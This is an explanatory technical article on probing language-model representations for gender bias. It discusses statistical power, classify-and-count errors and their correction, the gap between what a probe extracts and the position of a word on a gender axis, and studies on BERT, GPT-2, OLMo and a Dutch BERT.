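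When the groups are well separated and purity is low, the excess over 0.5 roughly equals the purity α, so α must be at least about 0.055, or 16 to 17 marked sentences out of 300. Below this level, even an ideal probe on a model that encodes a lot of gender information will usually give a result that looks like chance.

The threshold is a bare minimum, because at exactly that purity an ideal probe passes the test only half the time. To raise the power to 80%, 1.645 becomes 1.645 + 0.842, and the formula gives these approximate sample sizes:

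| Purity | Highest AUC | Sentences needed, one held-out test set | Sentences needed, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 870 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 230 | 450 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 64 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 32 | 62 |

These numbers assume an ideal probe, so real studies need more. In Hai and Li's tests on artificial data, trained probes reached a 50% detection rate only at 2 to 2.5 times the predicted purity. They recommend calling a null result below the threshold "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

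The cross-validation column is larger because Hai and Li found that the standard test gave too many false alarms. They replaced the model's vectors with random numbers, so that every detection was a mistake, and ran the whole procedure hundreds of times. A 5% test should give false alarms in 5% of these runs. Treating the five seeds as independent experiments produced them in 22–32% of runs, and using σ₀ without any reduction for the seeds still produced them in 7–11%. Multiplying σ₀ by 1.4 lowered the rate to 2–4%, so they used this correction for all their results. The correction failed only when they drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, where the duplicates raised the rate to 12%.

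Testing many words raises the risk of a false alarm. With 24 tests and the unadjusted σ₀, the chance of at least one was 83–95%. Bommasani and Liang's predictive tests cover 104 professions, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about five even if no profession had any association. All 24 of Hai and Li's detections at a purity of 0.3 remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

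### Layers and nonlinear probes

Hai and Li tested every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT. With mixed sentences, the last layer was never the best, and its AUC was 0.009–0.060 lower than the best layer's. In five of eight cases, the best layer was the first or second.

The result for the last layer agrees with the work on other word properties described earlier. The advantage of early layers probably doesn't apply to target-word probes, because Hai and Li's averaged vectors include the vector for "woman", which identifies the group before the model has processed the sentence. A probe that uses only the vector for "nurse" depends on the model to carry information from "woman" or "she" to that word, which takes at least one layer and may take several.

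Nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones. Across 72 combinations of model, contrast and purity, the median change in AUC relative to the linear probe was −0.015 for a small neural network and −0.068 for a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel. The linear probe detected group information in 69 cases, the neural network in 53 and the support vector machine in 46. One reason is that the purity law limits every classifier, as long as unmarked sentences lie midway between the groups. Another is that flexible classifiers easily fit chance patterns in a sample of 300.

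### Stereotypes in unmarked sentences

The purity law assumes that unmarked sentences contain no group information. To test this, Hai and Li took the gender probe they had trained on marked sentences and applied it to 160 unmarked ones, such as "The person works as a nurse". These covered 16 professions, nine of them mostly male and seven mostly female in US statistics. The probe separated sentences about mostly male professions from those about mostly female ones with an AUC of 0.688–0.873, depending on the model. Qwen had the highest AUC (0.873), followed by BERT (0.818).

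This result comes closer than any of their others to measuring a stereotype. The training sentences paired every profession equally with men and women, so the link between nurses and women must come from the model's vectors. Leaving the profession under study out of the training data would achieve much the same thing.

The reported p-values of 0.000024 or less are too low because their calculation treats all 160 sentences as independent, although each profession has ten similar sentences. If those ten give similar results, the effective sample size is 16 professions, σ₀ is 0.15 instead of 0.046, and AUC has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. The result for BERT and Qwen would still be significant, but an AUC of 0.688 would not.

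Hai and Li also trained probes directly on the unmarked sentences to predict each profession's stereotype, and AUC was 1.000 in every model. This shows very little, because the same profession could appear in both training and test sentences. Their folds kept each combination of template and profession together, but did not keep all sentences about a profession together, so a probe could succeed by memorising that nurses belong in one class and carpenters in the other.

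The purity law also holds less well when unmarked text contains stereotypes. When Hai and Li made three quarters of the unmarked labels follow the stereotype, AUC at the lowest purities stayed at 0.64–0.69 instead of falling towards 0.5. In natural text, then, a probe can score above chance even at low purity, and a high AUC doesn't show that it relied on explicit signs.

### What carries over to a target-word probe

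Unlike Bommasani and Liang's probes, Hai and Li's take averaged sentence vectors as input rather than the vector for one word. They also compare only two groups at a time, using English markers in fixed templates, and no human annotator labelled the sentences.

How unmarked text is labelled makes the biggest difference. Hai and Li give it a group label at random, while Bommasani and Liang's annotators would label it "none". A probe can learn to predict "none", so the ceiling of 0.755 and the threshold of 0.055 don't apply directly to a three-label probe. They are more relevant when labels come from outside the text, such as from a database of famous people.

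Purity still matters for a three-label probe because it determines how many examples of each group there are. Suppose people label 300 contexts for "nurse" and 90 of them indicate a gender. If 87% of those indicate women, as in Wikipedia, there are about 78 examples of women and 12 of men. Even if all 90 were available for testing, AUC between the two groups would have to exceed 0.65 to be significant, compared with 0.60 for 45 women and 45 men. For "carpenter", human labellers assigned no Wikipedia contexts to women, so the probe would have no examples of women to learn from. Researchers should therefore count labelled contexts per group and label more until the rarer group is large enough. Deliberately searching for rare cases, however, changes the label frequencies the probe learns.

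Researchers can train the probe on contexts with explicit signs of gender, balanced to have equal numbers of women and men in each profession, and then apply it to contexts that people labelled "none". If the probe consistently predicted women more often than men in these unmarked contexts for "nurse", that would be evidence that the model associates nurses with women even when the passage doesn't indicate gender.

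Like an over-regularised probe, a chance-level probe may give every context the most common label, which makes the bias score 1 or undefined, not zero. Researchers should check that the probe beats its baselines before they calculate a score. If it doesn't, they should report that they could not measure the association.

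## What did the probe find in BERT and GPT-2, and does the score describe the model?

Bommasani and Liang probed BERT to check that the measure gives sensible results, and GPT-2 to test the common hypothesis that training a language model amplifies the bias in its training data.

### BERT on Wikipedia

Bommasani and Liang applied the probe to BERT's final-layer vectors for eight professions in English Wikipedia. Six had a strong gender imbalance in US labour statistics for 2000, and the other two, "businessman" and "businesswoman", are explicitly gendered terms. In the signed scores below, −0.5 means every gendered context was about men, 0.5 means every one was about women, and 0 means an even split.

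| Profession | Text, human labels | Text, word lists | BERT, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | −0.5 | −0.368 | −0.384 |
| soldier | −0.473 | −0.358 | −0.389 |
| pilot | −0.417 | −0.265 | −0.33 |
| librarian | −0.105 | −0.275 | −0.333 |
| dancer | 0.167 | 0.039 | 0.09 |
| nurse | 0.373 | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| businessman | −0.5 | −0.341 | −0.232 |
| businesswoman | 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.5 |

All three methods give the same direction for every profession, but the sizes differ. For "nurse", people assigned 87% of the gendered contexts to women, and the probe assigned 61%.

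The probe's leans are smaller than those in the human labels for six professions and larger only for "librarian", as if BERT had weakened Wikipedia's associations. But they are larger than those in the word-list labels for seven of the eight professions, as if BERT had strengthened them. Both comparisons use the same model and text, so whether BERT appears to weaken or strengthen the associations depends on how the text was labelled.

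The probe's scores are much closer to those from the word lists (an average gap of 0.05) than to those from the human labels (0.14), even though the probe is supposed to imitate human annotators. One possible reason is that the vector for "nurse" indicates that "she" is nearby but not whom "she" refers to, and the word lists don't capture this either.

The row for "businessman" gives a rough idea of how often the probe errs. A score of −0.232 means the probe assigned 27% of the gendered contexts to women, and nearly all of these must be mistakes.

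No "carpenter" contexts were labelled "women", yet the probe predicted "women" for 12% of the gendered contexts in that row. A probe trained only on those labels could never do this, so it must have learned from other labels too, perhaps from a different sample or from several professions together. Bommasani and Liang don't specify which, although the mix of training labels strongly affects the score.

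### GPT-2 and its training text

For the second experiment, Bommasani and Liang chose GPT-2 Medium because it was the only language model they knew of whose training data, weights and a collection of generated text were all public. They compared a sample of text, the model's final-layer vectors for that sample, and 250,000 passages that GPT-2 had generated without a prompt. The sample, which stood in for the training text, was test data from the same distribution and should have almost the same associations.

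The published table gives the differences between the three scores:

| Profession | Vectors minus training text | Generated text minus vectors | Generated text minus training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 0.176 | −0.166 | 0.010 |
| librarian | 0.127 | −0.146 | −0.019 |
| businesswoman | 0.118 | −0.086 | 0.032 |
| dancer | 0.063 | −0.143 | −0.080 |
| nurse | 0.017 | −0.136 | −0.119 |
| businessman | −0.021 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
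| soldier | −0.041 | 0.089 | 0.049 |
| pilot | −0.063 | 0.066 | 0.003 |

Bommasani and Liang conclude that GPT-2's representations amplify gender bias relative to the training data, and that much of this bias does not appear in generated text. They found the generated text marginally less biased than the training data, which surprised them.

The caption doesn't define a positive number, which has two plausible interpretations. If the table compares the sizes of the biases, a positive number means more bias. On this reading, the bias grows from text to vectors for five professions and shrinks for three, with an average change of +0.047. The generated text is also on average 0.010 less biased than the training text, which fits the published summary.

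If the table compares signed scores, as the BERT table does, a positive number means a shift towards women from the text to the vectors. "Nurse", "dancer", "librarian" and "businesswoman" then shift towards women, and "pilot", "soldier" and "businessman" shift towards men. Seven of the eight shifts then match US stereotypes, which would be a coincidence under the other interpretation, so signed scores seem more likely. But "carpenter", which changes the most, then shifts against the stereotype. If shifts in the stereotyped direction count as positive, the average shift is only about 0.03. That average is close to zero if librarians in the training text are mostly men, as they are in Wikipedia.

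Under either interpretation, part of the change could come from switching methods, because Bommasani and Liang used word lists for both kinds of text and the probe for the vectors. In the last column, where both scores come from word lists, the changes average 0.045, ignoring signs, compared with 0.078 and 0.112 in the other two. In every row, the score moves one way when the probe replaces the word lists and the other way when the word lists replace the probe. A constant difference between the two methods would produce this pattern. So would a bias that, as Bommasani and Liang suggest, is present in the vectors but stays "dormant" when the model generates text.

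Replacing word-list labels with human labels for the same Wikipedia text changes the scores by 0.147 on average, almost twice the average change from GPT-2's training text to its vectors. It also increases the lean for seven of the eight professions, although no model is involved. If the same is true of GPT-2's training text, a probe that copied human labels perfectly would have appeared to show amplification even if the model had added nothing.

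### What a perfect probe would measure

Researchers could remove this problem by having people label the same contexts that the probe classifies. The comparison would still be flawed, because any difference between the probe's score and the text's score would come from the probe's mistakes. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that counting a perfect classifier's predictions always gives the true shares, which here are the shares in the human labels.

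If every context is about a woman or a man, the error in the women's share is

(men mistaken for women − women mistaken for men) / all contexts

Suppose people label 1,000 contexts for "carpenter" as 800 men and 200 women. The probe recognises 98% of the men but only 50% of the women:

| Human label | Contexts | Probe predicts "women" | Probe predicts "men" |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | 200 | 100 | 100 |
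| men | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 | 884 |

The women's share falls from 20% to 11.6%, and the signed score from −0.30 to −0.384. This looks like amplification by the model, although the probe was right for 88.4% of the contexts.

Such lopsided errors are normal when one label is more common in the training set, because the probe also learns how common each label is. If the set has four men for every woman, the probe predicts "women" only when the vector is more than four times as typical of women as of men.

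A simple model shows how the error depends on the amount of gender information in the vectors. Suppose, as in Hai and Li's purity law, that the vectors for women and men follow two equally wide bell curves with centres s standard deviations apart. An ideal probe trained on the 80:20 mix recognises a share Φ(s/2 − ln 4/s) of the women and Φ(s/2 + ln 4/s) of the men, where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. The term ln 4 comes from the ratio of four to one. The true score is −0.30 in every row:

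| Separation s | Women recognised | Men recognised | Predicted share of women | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 97% | 6.1% | −0.439 |
| 2 | 62% | 95% | 16.0% | −0.340 |
| 3 | 85% | 98% | 19.0% | −0.310 |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | 19.8% | −0.302 |

The model appears more biased when its vectors contain less gender information. If they contained none, the probe would predict "men" every time and the score would be −0.5. A researcher comparing two models could therefore conclude that the one with less gender information had the stronger stereotype.

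This problem is likely to be worse for GPT-2 than for BERT, because GPT-2's vector for a word contains no information from later words. In "The nurse finished her shift", a human annotator would choose "women" because of "her", but GPT-2's vector for "nurse" doesn't reflect "her", so the probe can only predict the label that is most common for similar vectors.

### Correcting the count

Researchers have long known about these errors in "classify and count". Forman described the method and its correction, the adjusted count, in 2005. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), the two-label correction goes back at least to Gart and Buck in 1966, and in 2001 Vucetic and Obradovic first presented it as a way to estimate label shares.

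The derivation, which *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) sets out, is short. Let π be the true share of women, r the share of women that the probe recognises, and f the share of men that it mistakes for women. The predicted share is then

predicted share = π r + (1 − π) f

and solving for π gives

π = (predicted share − f) / (r − f)

For the carpenters, this is (0.116 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.20, the share in the human labels.

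The formula in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* implies that a probe with these error rates gives the correct share of women without correction only when women make up 3.8% of the contexts. For a profession with equal numbers of women and men, it would predict 26% women, a signed score of −0.24. A probe trained mainly on contexts about men and applied to many professions could score some as leaning towards men when the text does not.

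The correction requires estimates of r and f from held-out labelled contexts, which may include few from the rarer group. With 20 women in the held-out set, an estimate of r = 0.50 has a standard error of 0.11. Estimates one standard error lower or higher, 0.39 or 0.61, would give a corrected share of 26% or 16%. The corrected share can also fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. If the probe predicted "women" for only 1% of contexts, the formula would give −2%. With three or more labels, including "none", each predicted share depends on all the true shares, so researchers have to solve a system of equations.

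The correction also assumes that the vectors for each group are distributed the same way in the held-out and new contexts, even if the mix of groups changes. Random samples from one corpus satisfy it. The assumption could fail if researchers estimated the error rates on Wikipedia and then applied the correction to text from Reddit.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses these methods to estimate the shares of social groups. It also describes a simpler alternative, which is to add up the classifier's probabilities instead of counting each prediction as 1 or 0. If ten vectors each have a 40% probability of "women", adding the probabilities gives four women, while counting predictions gives zero.

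This removes most of the error for a probe like Bommasani and Liang's because training adjusts the constant for each label until changing it no longer reduces the loss. At that point, a label's probabilities across the training contexts add up to the number of those contexts with that label, provided that regularisation doesn't penalise the constants. In new contexts from the same text, they should add up to approximately the right number. The amplification in the carpenter example therefore comes from turning uncertain probabilities into definite labels.

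Both methods recover the share of women in the text, not the model's own associations. Any information the uncorrected score contains about the model must be in the errors.

### Could the errors reveal a stereotype?

A defender of the probe could reply that these errors are what a bias measure should detect. Suppose BERT's vector for "carpenter" stays close to its usual vector for male carpenters even when the passage uses "she". The probe then fails to recognise many women because the stereotype has weakened the evidence of their gender in the vector. Other systems that use the same vectors would also be less likely to recognise them as women.

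There is evidence that language models combine gender and occupation in this way. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors for first names in four models. They used nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he". For each word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and copied each one, replacing the word with its counterpart. They then used the words' average vectors to calculate the direction that best separates the two words in each pair.

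They then tested this direction on 470 names placed in the same set of sentences. In OLMo-7B, a model with open training data, the position of a name's vector along this direction alone predicted the name's usual gender with 81% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full vectors. The position also shifted with the occupation in the sentence. "Nurse" moved it towards the female side, and "comedian" moved it towards the male side.

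An and colleagues studied how an occupation affects a name, while the probe depends on how "she" or a name affects the vector for an occupation, so their result makes the defence plausible but doesn't confirm it. Tests on a Dutch version of BERT, described in the next section, also suggest that stereotypes can override explicit signs of gender.

But the errors in the carpenter example can arise without a stereotype in the model, if the training labels are imbalanced and the vectors contain limited gender information. To interpret the score, researchers have to separate these errors from those caused by a stereotype.

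### Designs that could separate model from probe

Training the probe on equal numbers of women and men keeps it from favouring either group in uncertain cases, but it doesn't make the count accurate. With a separation of 2, a balanced probe classifies 84% of each group correctly. On the 800 men and 200 women it would predict 29.5% women, a score of −0.205. This understates the lean in the text, which the imbalanced probe exaggerated. Researchers should therefore compare the error rates for women and men rather than rely on the counts.

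For this comparison, researchers should again leave the profession under study out of the training data. If all of a model's vectors for "carpenter" are shifted towards men, a probe trained only on carpenters will move its boundary to compensate, hiding the shift. Suppose that a probe trained on other professions, with balanced data, correctly identifies the gender of 95% of male carpenters but 60% of female ones, and 95% of female nurses but 60% of male ones. Label frequencies can't explain why the probe misclassifies more women among carpenters but more men among nurses, so this would be good evidence of a stereotype in the vectors.

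Natural passages about women and men also differ in other ways. Wikipedia articles about male carpenters may more often concern the distant past, for example, and a probe could use this difference. Matched contexts avoid the problem by changing one word at a time, as An and colleagues did with names and gendered words. The invented example below gives the probe's score for "women" minus its score for "men", so that a positive number leads to the prediction "women":

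| Passage | carpenter | nurse |
|---|---|---|
| "She worked as a …" | 1 | 3 |
| "He worked as a …" | −3 | −1 |
| Midpoint | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 4 | 4 |

The difference between the two passages shows how clearly the vector reflects the pronoun, and the midpoint shows how far the profession itself shifts the vector towards one group. Here the pronoun is equally clear for both professions, but "carpenter" leans towards men and "nurse" towards women. If the model merely contained little gender information about carpenters, the difference would be smaller but the midpoint could still be zero. The bias score combines both effects into one number.

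Matched contexts also have a known reference point, because exactly half of them are about women. In GPT-2, the pronoun has to come before the profession, as it does here. The main drawback is that swapping words can produce unnatural passages, such as one about a pregnant man, and the model may process them unusually.

A baseline probe on static embeddings can show how much of the lean would appear without a contextual model. With a single target word, the static vector is the same in every context, so the probe always predicts the most common label. For the 800 men and 200 women, its score would be −0.5, purely because of the imbalance. A more demanding baseline would average the static vectors for the surrounding words, which include "she" and "he".

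If this second baseline also moved the score from −0.30 to about −0.38, researchers would not need to attribute the change to BERT. The two probes could still make different mistakes and get similar scores, so researchers should compare them context by context. The most informative cases would be women carpenters whom the static probe correctly classifies as women and the BERT probe does not, because the passage contained the evidence but the probe could not recover it from BERT's vector.

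The GPT-2 experiment also needs to use the same labels for text and vectors. Researchers could train the probe on word-list labels or have people label both kinds of text. They could also run the probe on GPT-2's vectors for both its generated text and the training text, and so compare the two using the same method.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

Bommasani and Liang had to use GPT-2 because so few models had public training data. The Allen Institute for AI has since released several generations of OLMo with their training data and intermediate versions, and the Pythia models are similarly open. But no one appears to have published a study that repeats the experiment on such a model, with a probe trained on group labels and a comparison with the training text.

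In the closest study, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared OLMo 7B's output with its training text, Dolma, for 220 occupations. They sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and generated more than 3 million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …". They scored both the training text and the output using gendered words, which avoided switching from word lists to a probe. Their score for an occupation is how far the women's share is from one half, which is the absolute value of Bommasani and Liang's signed score.

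| Material | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT (trained further on example answers) | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct (also trained on preferences between answers) | 0.25 |

The base model's output was more biased than its training text, while GPT-2's was marginally less biased. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Thaler and colleagues prompted the model with an occupation, while GPT-2 generated its text without a prompt. Thaler and colleagues also looked for gendered words within single sentences of the training text, Dolma, but across whole responses from the model, and they discarded responses with words for both genders.

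The increase from 0.25 to 0.35 may also reflect a general shift towards men rather than stronger stereotypes. Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned towards women in Dolma, and the base model mentioned women less often in general. When most occupations already lean towards men, such a shift raises the average score even if the differences between occupations stay the same.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a shift in the other direction in OLMo 3. They asked four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' gender. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of further training as in the base model, and 3.14 times as high after the last.

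The data for the first stage did not explain the change. It contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. A model's associations can therefore move away from those in its training data, the kind of change the GPT-2 experiment was meant to detect. However, Gadhia and colleagues measured this in generated stories, not in the vectors.

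They also counted a classifier's labels, but they reported its errors. On 9,600 stories whose prompts specified a gender, the classifier's label matched the prompt in 90.5% of cases, was the other gender in 5.5% and was "none" in 4.0%. With separate figures for women and men, readers could correct the counts.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 2 and Pythia models through training. For pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, they measured which sentence the model assigned a higher probability and how often the relevant words occurred together in samples of its training text. The two measures were uncorrelated before training but consistently positively correlated from step 2,000 onwards, so the models tended to favor the stereotypes that were common in their training text. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes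 rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of the initial training.

Saved versions like these would allow a better test than the original GPT-2 experiment. Researchers could run the same labelled contexts through a model before training and at several later points. The text, labels and balance between groups would stay fixed, so they could not explain a change in the score. But the score could still change simply because the vectors had gained or lost gender information, as in the table of separations above, so the midpoints from matched contexts would be more informative than the probe's counts.

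Such a test should also include models trained from different random starting points. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a Pythia model that differed only in their starting points. The overall bias score on one benchmark varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. The same kind of random variation could partly explain a change in one profession's score in a single model.

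## What do other classifier-based measures of group information measure?

Researchers use "probing for bias" to describe at least three measurements. Bommasani and Liang count how often a probe predicts each group. Other studies measure extractability, or how easily a classifier can recover the group from the vectors, usually using accuracy or description length. Others learn an axis from words that clearly refer to one group, such as "woman" and "man", and measure the position of a word like "nurse" along it.

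These measurements can disagree on the same data. In the invented example below, each vector is a single number, its position on an axis between men (negative) and women (positive). Each profession occurs in four contexts:

| Profession | Contexts about women | Contexts about men |
|---|---|---|
| teacher | 1, 3 | −3, −1 |
| nurse | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| pilot | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |

Suppose we train a separate probe for each profession and, to keep the example small, count its predictions on the same four contexts:

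| Profession | Signed score from predicted groups | AUC | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| nurse | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| pilot | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The probe for "nurse" puts its boundary at 3 and classifies every context correctly. It predicts two women and two men, so the score based on predicted groups is 0, even though all four vectors are on the women's side of the axis. The vectors for "pilot" contain no usable information about gender, so the probe always predicts the most common label, "men", which gives the most extreme score possible. "Pilot" is therefore the most biased word according to predicted groups, while "nurse" is the most biased according to position. Extractability doesn't distinguish "nurse" from "teacher". A model that processes "she" and "he" correctly should produce a high AUC for "teacher", so that AUC isn't a sign of bias.

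### Recovering gender from ELMo

In an early study of extractability, *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to recover a person's gender from ELMo's vector for an occupation word. They collected sentences in which an occupation word and a gendered word refer to the same person, such as "the engineer went back to her home". They used 539 for training and 62 for testing, and added a gender-swapped copy of each so that women and men were equally common. The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can learn curved boundaries. It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women.

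If these figures come from the test sentences, they correspond to about 59 and 50 correct answers out of 62. The 14.5-percentage-point gap then has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 26 points, so it is probably real but could be small.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that ELMo represents information about men more accurately. Alternatively, the classifier's boundary may have been slightly too far towards the women's side, which would raise accuracy for men and lower it for women. An AUC would help distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on where the boundary is. If we counted this classifier's predictions, we would also estimate that 57% of the sentences were about men, when exactly half were.

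The same study compared each occupation's vectors in original and gender-swapped sentences and found two main directions in the differences. One separated sentences about women from sentences about men. The other seemed to separate the occupations themselves, grouping words like "lawyer" and "developer" apart from words like "cashier" and "nurse". This second pattern suggests that the gender of the person in the sentence and the gender stereotype of the occupation can be encoded in different directions, though the evidence for it is a plot of a few sentence pairs.

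### Recovering gender after "debiasing"

The extractability of gender information can stay high even after researchers remove a gender axis. Several groups have tried to "debias" static embeddings this way. One well-known method sets the position of every gender-neutral word on that axis to zero. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether this removes the gender information or only hides it.

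They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards women or men before debiasing, half from each side. They trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them to predict which way each word had originally leaned, and tested it on the other 4,000. Accuracy was 98.25% with the original vectors and still 88.88% with the debiased ones. With GloVe vectors trained to confine gender information to a single entry, accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary GloVe.

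Debiasing changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she", but it leaves most of the distances between neutral words almost unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", yet it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained to recognise some of these words as originally biased towards women can therefore identify the others.

The classifier may be recognising topics instead of gender. The most strongly leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "diets" on one side and "rookie" and "teammates" on the other, so a classifier could sort many of them correctly by telling family and health from sport. Leaving out words with weaker leans also makes the task easier. But Gonen and Goldberg argue that real discrimination is likely to work through such correlations, for example when a program that screens CVs favours men because of words that men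 use more often. Either way, a position of zero on the axis doesn't show that the vectors are free of gender information.

A newer model gave a similar result for sentiment. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguished positive from negative texts with an AUC of 0.909, using vectors from Qwen3-4B. After the researchers removed the model's pleasantness axis and retrained the classifier, the AUC was 0.907.

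Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classification test on ELMo, using one random sentence for each word. Accuracy averaged 85.56% over ten runs. They also measured the position of professions relative to a gender axis by average absolute cosine, which was 0.03 in ELMo and 0.08 in word2vec. By that measure, ELMo appears to have less than half the gender bias of word2vec, but a classifier could still recover most of the gender labels from ELMo.

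Neither number allows a clean comparison with static embeddings. The gender labels came from a static embedding, so its vectors naturally predict them best. The cosines also depend on how many entries the vectors have. The average absolute cosine between two random directions is about 0.8/√d for vectors with d entries. That is 0.046 for word2vec's 300 entries and 0.025 for ELMo's 1,024, so part of the drop from 0.08 to 0.03 could occur without any change in bias.

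### How a boundary becomes an axis

The axes so far came from differences between vectors, such as "he" minus "she". A linear support vector machine provides another way to find one. It separates two sets of labelled vectors with a flat boundary, chosen to be as far as possible from the nearest vectors on either side. If no boundary separates them perfectly, training allows some errors at a penalty. The boundary consists of all vectors x for which

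w · x + b = 0

where w is the classifier's list of weights and b is its constant. The weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary, so moving along w is the shortest way from one side to the other. This direction is the axis, and a word's position on it is its projection:

position = (w · x) / |w|

Adding b/|w| gives the word's distance from the boundary, with a sign that shows the side.

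In the two-number example from earlier, "woman" is (0, 1) and "man" is (1, 0). The boundary halfway between them has w = (−1, 1) and b = 0. "Nurse", at (3, 4), has a position of (−3 + 4)/√2 = 0.71, on the women's side. "Carpenter", at (4, 3), has a position of −0.71, on the men's side.

A linear group probe's weights also define axes, but they differ from a gender axis mainly in their training data. Researchers learn a gender axis from words like "woman" and "man", so the position of "nurse" can't reflect labels that people gave to nurses. Hai and Li's test on unmarked sentences, such as "The person works as a nurse", has the same advantage. But the gender axis depends on the chosen words, and in a support vector machine the few vectors nearest the boundary determine it completely.

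Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) used an axis of this kind in *The Birth of Bias* to track gender bias through a model's training. They trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and projected its static input vectors for 54 occupations onto the axis. The occupations spread out along the axis fastest during the first half of the first pass through the text. Their positions eventually correlated at about 0.4 with US labour statistics, much more weakly than the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found for 50 occupations in GloVe.

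Van der Wal and colleagues then removed the axis from the vectors. The average lean of occupations associated with women fell sharply, but that of occupations associated with men rose. Both fell only after the researchers removed several more axes. A single axis therefore didn't capture all the gender information in the vectors, and it captured that information unequally for the two groups.

### A Dutch BERT and the woman plumber

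In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) applied this method to contextual representations. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, and saved versions of it across 100 passes through the text (epochs). From each version, they took the final-layer vectors for almost 10,000 occurrences of gendered words in natural sentences. The words formed 31 pairs, such as "broer" (brother) and "zus" (sister), with at most 200 occurrences of each word. They left out "zij", which can mean "she" or "they", and "haar", which can mean "her" or "hair".

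A linear support vector machine then learned to separate the female words from the male ones. Cross-validation kept all occurrences of a word in the same fold, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising words. Accuracy started near 50%, passed 68% by the end of epoch 2 and levelled off just above 92% from about epoch 20. The model also got suddenly better at predicting hidden words between epochs 16 and 20, so the clearer separation of gender may have been part of a general improvement.

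Gender information was also spread across more of the vector in the Dutch model than in van der Wal and colleagues' LSTM. A classifier using one entry of the vector reached about 90% accuracy in the LSTM, while the best single entry in the Dutch model gave about 77%, and removing that entry from the full vector made almost no difference.

These accuracies measure how easily a classifier can extract gender from words that are themselves gendered. Klein and colleagues wrote 5,148 short sentences, such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (The woman is a plumber), to test whether context can change a profession's position on the axis. They projected the profession's vector onto the axis and counted the projection as correct if it was on the side of the subject's gender. A pairing was stereotypical if the subject's gender matched the majority of workers in that profession, according to Dutch labour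 statistics for 2024.

Many Dutch professions have two forms. The neutral form, such as "directeur" (director), was historically masculine but now refers to anyone, while a form with a suffix, such as "directrice", refers only to women. Overall, accuracy was 82.5% for stereotypical pairings and 43.7% for anti-stereotypical ones, but it varied greatly with the form:

| Subject | Form of the profession | Stereotypical (%) | Anti-stereotypical (%) |
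|---|---|---|---|
| man | neutral | 93 | 40 |
| woman | neutral | 60 | 9 |
| woman | female suffix | 97 | 83 |

When a woman was the subject and the profession was a neutral word for a mostly male job, like "loodgieter", the vector was on the women's side only 9% of the time. Rearranging the figures shows how little the subject mattered:

| Profession, neutral form | On the women's side, subject is a man (%) | On the women's side, subject is a woman (%) |
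|---|---|---|
| Mostly male workers | 7 | 9 |
| Mostly female workers | 60 | 60 |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made a difference of two percentage points for mostly male professions and no difference for mostly female ones. The side depended almost entirely on the profession and its suffix.

The errors were concentrated on women in mostly male jobs and men in mostly female jobs, which supports the argument that a probe's errors can reveal a stereotype. The training set had 5,170 occurrences of male words, 4,798 of female words, and no professions, so imbalanced labels are not a plausible explanation.

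Klein and colleagues conclude that context often fails to override learned associations. That is true of which side of the axis the vectors fall on, but the vectors may still contain information about the subject's gender. In the invented dataset, all four vectors for "nurse" are on the women's side, yet a probe trained on those vectors could separate the women from the men perfectly. The subject's gender may also have its own direction, as in ELMo. Training a classifier on the professions' vectors would test this, as would comparing a profession's average position after "man" with its average position after "vrouw".

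Klein and colleagues' formula also leaves out the constant b. It uses the sign of w · x as the prediction, which matches the classifier's own decision only if b is close to zero. Leaving out b shifts every word's score by the same amount, so it could have exaggerated the model's tendency to place neutral forms on the men's side, but it couldn't have created the difference between professions. The model also learned from very little text by BERT's standards, so a larger model might respond more strongly to the subject.

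### An axis of pleasantness

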